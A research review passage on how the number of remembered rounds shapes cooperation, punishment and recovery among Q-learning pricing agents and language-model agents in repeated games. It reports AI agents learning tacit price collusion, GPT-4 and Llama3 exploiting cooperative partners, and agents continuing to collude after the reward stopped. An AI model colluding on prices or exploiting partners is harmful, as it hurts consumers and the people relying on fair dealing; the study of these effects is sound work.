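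A strategy that restores cooperation from every state can still deter defection. Win-stay lose-shift does both if b/c is at least 2, even though its players punish an accidental cooperation during mutual defection just as they punish a defection. But a return is weak evidence of deterrence, since even pairs with randomly filled tables returned 70% of the time, though they took 14 periods instead of five.

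The profit calculations are better evidence. A single forced price cut lost money in 92% of the new pairs, close to Calvano and colleagues' figure. The researchers then calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed rule, allowing any number of price changes. This plan raised profits by an average of 17.5%, and at least one program could gain in all but one pair. A firm that knew its rival's rule would therefore usually deviate, but with a more complex series of price changes than the standard test allows, much as a player has to alternate between defecting and cooperating to exploit tit for two tats.

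Calvano and colleagues found that in about half their sessions neither program could improve on its learned behaviour along the usual price path. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* attributes the difference to the kind of deviation they checked, in which a program changes one price and then returns to its learned rule. Shorter training also explains some of the difference. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%.

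*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* used a more advanced learning method, with neural networks instead of tables, and let programs choose any price in a continuous range. The programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, but punishment made a one-period deviation unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. When it did not, the profit from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent, so a learner would have had little reason to notice it.

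The recovery times also apply only to programs that trained together. When *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* paired programs from different training runs and switched learning off, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The learned rules were incompatible, like those of all-or-none players with different windows. When Calvano and colleagues gave programs new partners but left learning on, profits collapsed, then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

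### Rules that learners reach in the prisoner's dilemma

Strategies over 15 prices are hard to classify, so Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had similar Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and a reward R of 32, 40 or 48. They compared the results with human play at four discount factors. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve combinations of reward and discount factor, and the difference was significant in eight.

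When learners cooperated and always faced the same partner, they often used tit for tat or win-stay lose-shift and rarely grim. Some learned a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they never settle into cooperation, with or without mistakes.

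When learners trained in larger groups with changing partners, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim became common. The training arrangement can therefore determine whether a learner ever forgives a defection, even if it remembers the same number of rounds.

A one-round window does limit these learners when R = 32. A defector then gains 18 from defecting once and loses only 7 in each following round of mutual defection. An all-or-none rule needs three rounds of punishment to deter defection at δ = 0.95 and four at δ = 0.9, so k must be at least 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Win-stay lose-shift punishes for only one round, which is too short.

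*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that learners with k = 1 can reach win-stay lose-shift. Just before that, they defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, the estimated value of doing so falls, until it drops below the estimate for cooperating. From then on they keep cooperating. The result depends on three assumptions, and simulated learners did not reach win-stay lose-shift when their starting estimates broke any one of them.

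This intermediate stage produces the same cycle as win-shift-lose-shift, so some of Kasberger and colleagues' learners may have stopped there. During this stage, the learners do not update their estimates for rounds in which only one player defected. The retaliation in the finished rule therefore comes from earlier estimates, and the learners have not tested it against a partner who otherwise cooperates.

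*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) describes its approach as deep reinforcement learning, but its Q-learners use a table with four states, one for each possible result of the last round. Its main finding concerns ready-made rules competing in an evolving population. Three rules with two rounds of memory together made up 61% of the population, compared with 26% for four rules with one round. Two of the three, tit for two tats and a version of grim, overlook a first defection, so their success may come from leniency rather than longer memory as such.

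### Why longer windows are harder to learn

In the prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learner that remembers both players' moves in the last k rounds has 4^k states and must estimate the value of two actions in each. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, random trials updated each estimate about 20 times. The table shows how many rounds of random play a learner would need to update each estimate that many times.

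| k | States | Estimates | Rounds of random play for 20 updates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 160 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 640 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 40,960 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | About 42 million |

The number of estimates grows much faster with 15 prices. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 multiplies it by 225, to 759,375.

Actual training covers the possible records less evenly than random play does. Once two learners mostly cooperate, nearly all their experience comes from the record that shows only cooperation. A single defection then creates k different records as it moves through the k-round window, and the learner has to estimate each one separately, without applying what it learns about one to the others. A learner that only counted its partner's defections would treat these k records as a single state, out of k + 1 in total. Neural networks can also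 apply one experience to many similar records.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* tested a larger table by adding prices instead of remembered periods. Going from 15 to 100 prices raises the number of states from 225 to 10,000. With the same amount of training, the average price fell from 64% to 24% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller effect, as their learners still earned 70% of a cartel's extra profit with 100 prices, but they measured profit instead of price and trained until behaviour settled. Longer memory also enlarges the table, so it could reduce cooperation only because the learners have not finished learning, even if a fully trained pair would recover quickly from a defection.

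### Inferring a partner's intentions

A program can also use past behavior to infer what kind of partner it has. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that estimates the probability that its partner is another agent of the same kind. It weights the partner's payoff in proportion to that probability. In the donation game, it cooperates if the probability is above c/b.

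The agent also estimates what its partner believes about it. If Alice withholds help from a partner who has just withheld help from her, an observer can see this as justified retaliation and keep a good opinion of her. CAPRI players need the exact moves from three rounds to make this distinction.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report population shares and payoffs, not recovery times, but we can work out the recovery from their rules in a simple case. Suppose that b/c = 3, that 1% of moves go wrong, and that Alice considers three types of partner. At first she gives a 50% probability to Bob being like her, 25% to his being selfish and 25% to his always cooperating. Her response to a defection depends on when it happens:

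| When Bob defects | Probability that he is selfish | Probability that he is like Alice | Alice's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 97% | 2% | Defect |
| After one cooperative round | 25% | 50% | Cooperate |
| After two cooperative rounds | 0.3% | 66% | Cooperate |

A longer record of cooperation makes Alice more forgiving, because a selfish partner would probably have defected sooner. After two cooperative rounds, she does not retaliate against one defection, and recovery time is 1. If Bob defects by mistake in the first round, Alice retaliates once. Bob understands why and keeps cooperating, which restores her estimate to 50%, and both cooperate from the next round on. CAPRI produces the same moves.

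In evolutionary simulations, the agent outcompeted fixed rules such as tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift under most conditions and sustained cooperation at higher error rates. But in the simple case above, each cooperative round cancels the evidence from one defection, so Bob can alternate between cooperating and defecting without ever provoking Alice. To catch him, she would have to consider the possibility that her partner is the type who alternates.

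## Language-model agents shown a limited history

A large language model keeps no record of a game between moves. Before each move, a program sends it a new prompt with the rules and a list of past rounds, and k is the number of rounds listed. The experimenter can set k exactly, as for a Q-learner, but does not write the rule that turns the list into a move. That rule comes from the model's training, so the experimenter has to infer it from how the model plays.

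*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) is a large study of how k affects these agents. Each line of the history they see gives both players' moves in one round and the resulting payoff. The prompt also includes the round number, a 99% chance of another round, and the instruction to maximise the model's long-run total. The model reasons in writing before it chooses a move, but later prompts omit that reasoning. An agent that defected as a punishment therefore sees the defection but not the reason for it, which it has to infer from the order of moves.

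The history shown to the agent includes its own moves, so retaliation can prolong the conflict after the original defection has dropped out of that history, as happens under grim trigger.

### Cooperation with 0 to 80 visible rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, each playing against copies of itself, with nine window lengths from 0 to 80. Games ran for up to 500 rounds, with three runs of each combination. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three other games:

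- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the trust game, two players with different payoffs choose whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection pays 4.

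These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Model and game | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 92.7% | 98.7% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 82.6% | 71.3% | 64.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust | 37.8% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 34.8% |
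| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperates 84.9% of the time at k = 3 but loses most of that cooperation by k = 5. Five of the other six models almost always cooperate in the same game at every window of one round or more.

The students described earlier cooperated most when they could see two past rounds, but the window that produces the most cooperation differs among these models. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperates with k = 1 and cooperates half the time with k = 2. In the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation rate rises from 0.4% with k = 1 to 99.2% with k = 2.

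Liu and colleagues call a combination of model and game "immune" if cooperation stays at 95% or higher at every window length, and "cursed" otherwise. They classify 18 of the 28 combinations as cursed. They classify Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game as immune, although its cooperation drops to 90.2% at k = 10. Cooperation falls between k = 2 and k = 80 in all 18 cursed combinations, but Mistral-7B loses only 3 points in the trust game, 9 in the traveler's dilemma and 12 in the prisoner's dilemma. A safer claim is that longer windows clearly reduced cooperation in the other 15, by at least 21 points each.

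All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and date from 2025 or earlier. They are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the averages reveal about recovery

These figures don't measure recovery time, because Liu and colleagues did not make an agent defect at a chosen moment and track what happened next. Where agents cooperated 100% of the time, they had no defection to recover from, so they could have been following any rule from unconditional cooperation to grim trigger.

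The payoffs allow a rough check on whether cooperation returned. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection yields 100 per round and mutual cooperation 200. GPT-OSS-20B agents with k = 20 averaged 109. When Liu and colleagues discounted each later round by 1%, which puts about 64% of the weight on the first 100 of 500 rounds, the average was 129. If payoffs were fairly steady within each part of the game, the agents averaged about 145 per round in the first 100 rounds and 100 in the rest, which would mean they cooperated for a while and then stopped for good. The earliest defections had left the 20-round window long before the end, so the defections the agents still saw were their own later ones.

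Some averages also combine very different outcomes. In the traveler's dilemma with k = 40, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three runs. This is consistent with nearly constant cooperation in one run and hardly any in the other two. A lower average at a longer window can therefore mean that cooperation collapsed in more pairs, even if the others recovered just as quickly.

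### Why cooperation falls

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both moves stay on the list of past rounds for many rounds, so the list fills with defections until the model continues the pattern. Some of the models' written reasoning fits this account. With k = 2, Gemma-3-12B switched to cooperation in round 3 of a trust game to break a run of defections. With k = 80, it wrote in round 256 that its partner always defected, and it defected too. In a public goods game with k = 20, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned that it would contribute only after both other players had contributed in the same round, but if all three copies follow that rule, none of them contributes first.

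Liu and colleagues also counted words in 378,000 samples of reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B used cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" 57% less often at k = 80 than at k = 2, and defensive words such as "betray" slightly less often. They conclude that long histories weaken forward-looking thought rather than increase suspicion. The word counts are weak evidence about cause, because the list of forward-looking phrases includes variants of "maintain cooperation", which a model is more likely to write when the players are already cooperating.

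Four experiments test the causes more directly. The first pairs agents with different windows. In the trust game, the agent with k = 2 cooperated more than its k = 80 partner in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. However, one role in this game gains 10 points by defecting against a cooperator while the other loses 4, and the short-memory agent was always Player 1, so part of the gap may come from the roles.

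The public goods game has no such roles. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with k = 2 played with two that had k = 80, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 70.6% and 48.8%. Since all three agents were in the same game, the longer record itself seems to have lowered cooperation. The gap was only 5 points for Gemma-3-12B and 1 point or less for the two Llama models. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B agents contributed about 89% of the time, more than groups in which everyone had k = 2, so long-memory agents did not always lower a group's contributions.

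#### Replacing the history

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the trust-game list at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Only the most recent rounds were real. The first two columns of the table give the ordinary results for comparison:

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real + 78 invented | 20 real + 60 invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
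| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% | 54% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% | 30% |

Agents can still cooperate when shown a long list of past rounds, if the list shows a good past. All five models cooperated more with two real rounds and 78 invented ones than with the two real rounds alone, so the invented rounds not only hid old defections but also gave the partner a good reputation. A long window might therefore help a pair recover from one defection after many rounds of cooperation. Liu and colleagues' ordinary games cannot test this, because their agents start with an empty record and may defect before they have built up a good one.

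They also ran a version in the traveler's dilemma in which the invented rounds included some complete defections. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time, compared with 42% when all the invented rounds were cooperative. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52% to 29%, while the two Llama models stayed at about 100%.

#### Changing how the model reasons

Liu and colleagues tested whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation by training Mistral-7B further on 1,751 samples of reasoning from the public goods game. Another model had selected samples that showed forward-looking reasoning. With k = 80, cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game. It also rose in three games that the training had not covered, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

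The cooperative move has a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so the model had not just memorised a label. But it may have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does, rather than to forgive. Liu and colleagues selected the samples by their style of reasoning, not by the chosen move, but 98% of samples with that style ended in cooperation. The trained agents played only against copies of themselves. A match against a partner who keeps defecting would show whether they can still retaliate.

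The last experiment removed the written reasoning, so the model answered with only a move. With k = 80, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in four and left seven unchanged. The largest rise was from 7% to 100%, for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game. Even without written reasoning, however, a longer window could reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% at k = 2 to 25% at k = 80.

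Some of the models that answered with only a move also seem to have ignored the record. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B never contributed at eight of the nine window lengths, but at k = 3 it contributed 79% of the time, close to its 71% with reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B also behaved differently at k = 3 in the trust game, cooperating 61% of the time there and always at the other windows from k = 1 up. The k = 3 runs may have used the wrong prompt.

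### The effect of training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, asked when in a model's training the effect appears. They compared seven families of small open-weight models at three stages: the base model, which has learned only to continue text; the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and the model after a last stage of training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds with k = 2 or k = 40.

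| Training stage | Average change in cooperation from k = 2 to k = 40 | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 point | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −11 points | 7 of 7 |

(The averages cover the six games with a choice between two moves.)

Most of the change appears when the model learns to imitate example answers. The further 3-point drop in the last stage is small enough to be due to chance. The same list of past rounds can affect two versions of one model quite differently, much as two pattern rules with the same k can produce different recoveries.

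One part of the study tested whether the models use past rounds to plan ahead. The researchers told agents in a public goods game that the current round was the last, and either showed or hid records from earlier games. In a last round, an agent always scores more by keeping its point, regardless of what happened before. But showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points on average after supervised fine-tuning and by 12 points after the final training stage. Some of the models may be matching past behaviour instead of calculating what retaliation will achieve. However, the effect varied widely between model families, and hiding the records also shortened the prompt.

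*Coopshift* also gave models scripted histories, including one in which all players cooperated for 20 rounds and then all but the tested player defected. This condition nearly tests how past cooperation affects forgiveness, but the published results average it with 21 others.

### Imposing a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested the effect of a single defection. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. The prompt contained the whole history, so the defection remained visible in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again. It behaved similarly when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the cover story or the length of the game.

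Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but it may also have been exploiting its partner. The partner never retaliated, and defecting against a cooperator scored 10, while mutual cooperation scored 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which looks more like exploitation than a refusal to forgive. Win-stay lose-shift also never returns to cooperation against such a partner.

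When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. The history window and the rules of the game stayed the same, so this information alone was enough to change its response. Human players also became more lenient when they knew that moves could go wrong.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a second controlled test. Two agents choose quantities, and a smaller quantity is more cooperative. In round 6 the experimenters made one agent choose 5.625, and the other raised its own quantity to 5. They then made the first agent choose 2.5, and the other immediately went back to 3.75, the level that is best for the pair when both choose it. Because 2.5 is well below 3.75, the test doesn't show whether the second agent would also have gone back if the first had only returned to 3.75.

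Models also differ greatly in how readily they retaliate. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a GPT model set up to be fair cooperated only about 2% of the time after a round in which only its partner had defected. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving towards opponents who defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama3 exploited any opponent who did not always cooperate.

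*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. Newer models show no clear trend in cooperation, so a recovery time measured in one model may not apply to its successor.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares repetition with other ways of sustaining cooperation between language-model agents, including reputation, contracts and mediators. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the public goods game and a trust game. According to *The Memory Curse*, *CoopEval* found that repetition works less well when partners change from round to round. A list of recent rounds is less useful in that case because it may contain little information about the current partner.

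### What to keep in the prompt

A developer can limit an agent's history by showing only the last k rounds, replacing the history with a summary, or removing selected parts. The first method has the most evidence behind it. In most of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, agents that saw two rounds cooperated more than agents that saw 80. But all these agents faced copies of themselves. None of the experiments included a partner that knew how many rounds the agent could see, and such a partner could space out its defections, as it could against tit for two tats.

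A short list can also erase an established habit of working together. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this with GPT-6-Luna, a much newer model. Pairs of agents had learned to collude for a reward, which the researchers then stopped without telling them. The researchers continued play from five such histories. Agents that could remember only the last two episodes colluded in none of the first five episodes after the reward stopped. Agents with their full history colluded in 72% of those episodes and 72% of the next five. Losing the habit was good in this case, but useful cooperation might depend on memory in the same way. A single defection in a long partnership takes up half of a two-round list, but only one round in 80 on a long list.

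Summaries could keep the good reputation without the full list, but the evidence for them comes from a different kind of game. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of agents had to develop a shared code. When the code was large, agents that relied on a list of recent rounds reached an accuracy of 0.34 to 0.52, whether the list covered 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds. Agents that also kept their own notes reached 0.94 with a ten-round list.

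Notes can therefore carry information well beyond the window, but in a prisoner's dilemma they could also preserve a grudge. If Alice writes "Bob cannot be trusted", that note would remain long after his defection had left the window. A better note would record whether the offence has been settled, as contrite tit for tat does with good and bad standing. Experiments could compare the two kinds of note after one imposed defection.

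The experiment with invented rounds is the closest evidence on selective forgetting. It shows that removing old defections from view can greatly raise cooperation, but the agents were given a false record. An agent facing a partner who always defects would see two defections after 78 rounds of apparent cooperation, and might keep cooperating. Deleting old defections without inventing rounds would be more honest, but it would still hide a long pattern of abuse.

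Developers could also leave the record complete and add information about why a defection happened. Some accidental defections come from the software. In the simulations described in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection if it cannot read a model's answer after one retry, and this looks like a deliberate defection to the partner. Marking that round as a technical fault would take very little effort, and GPT-4's response to being told about mistakes suggests that the label could prevent some retaliation.
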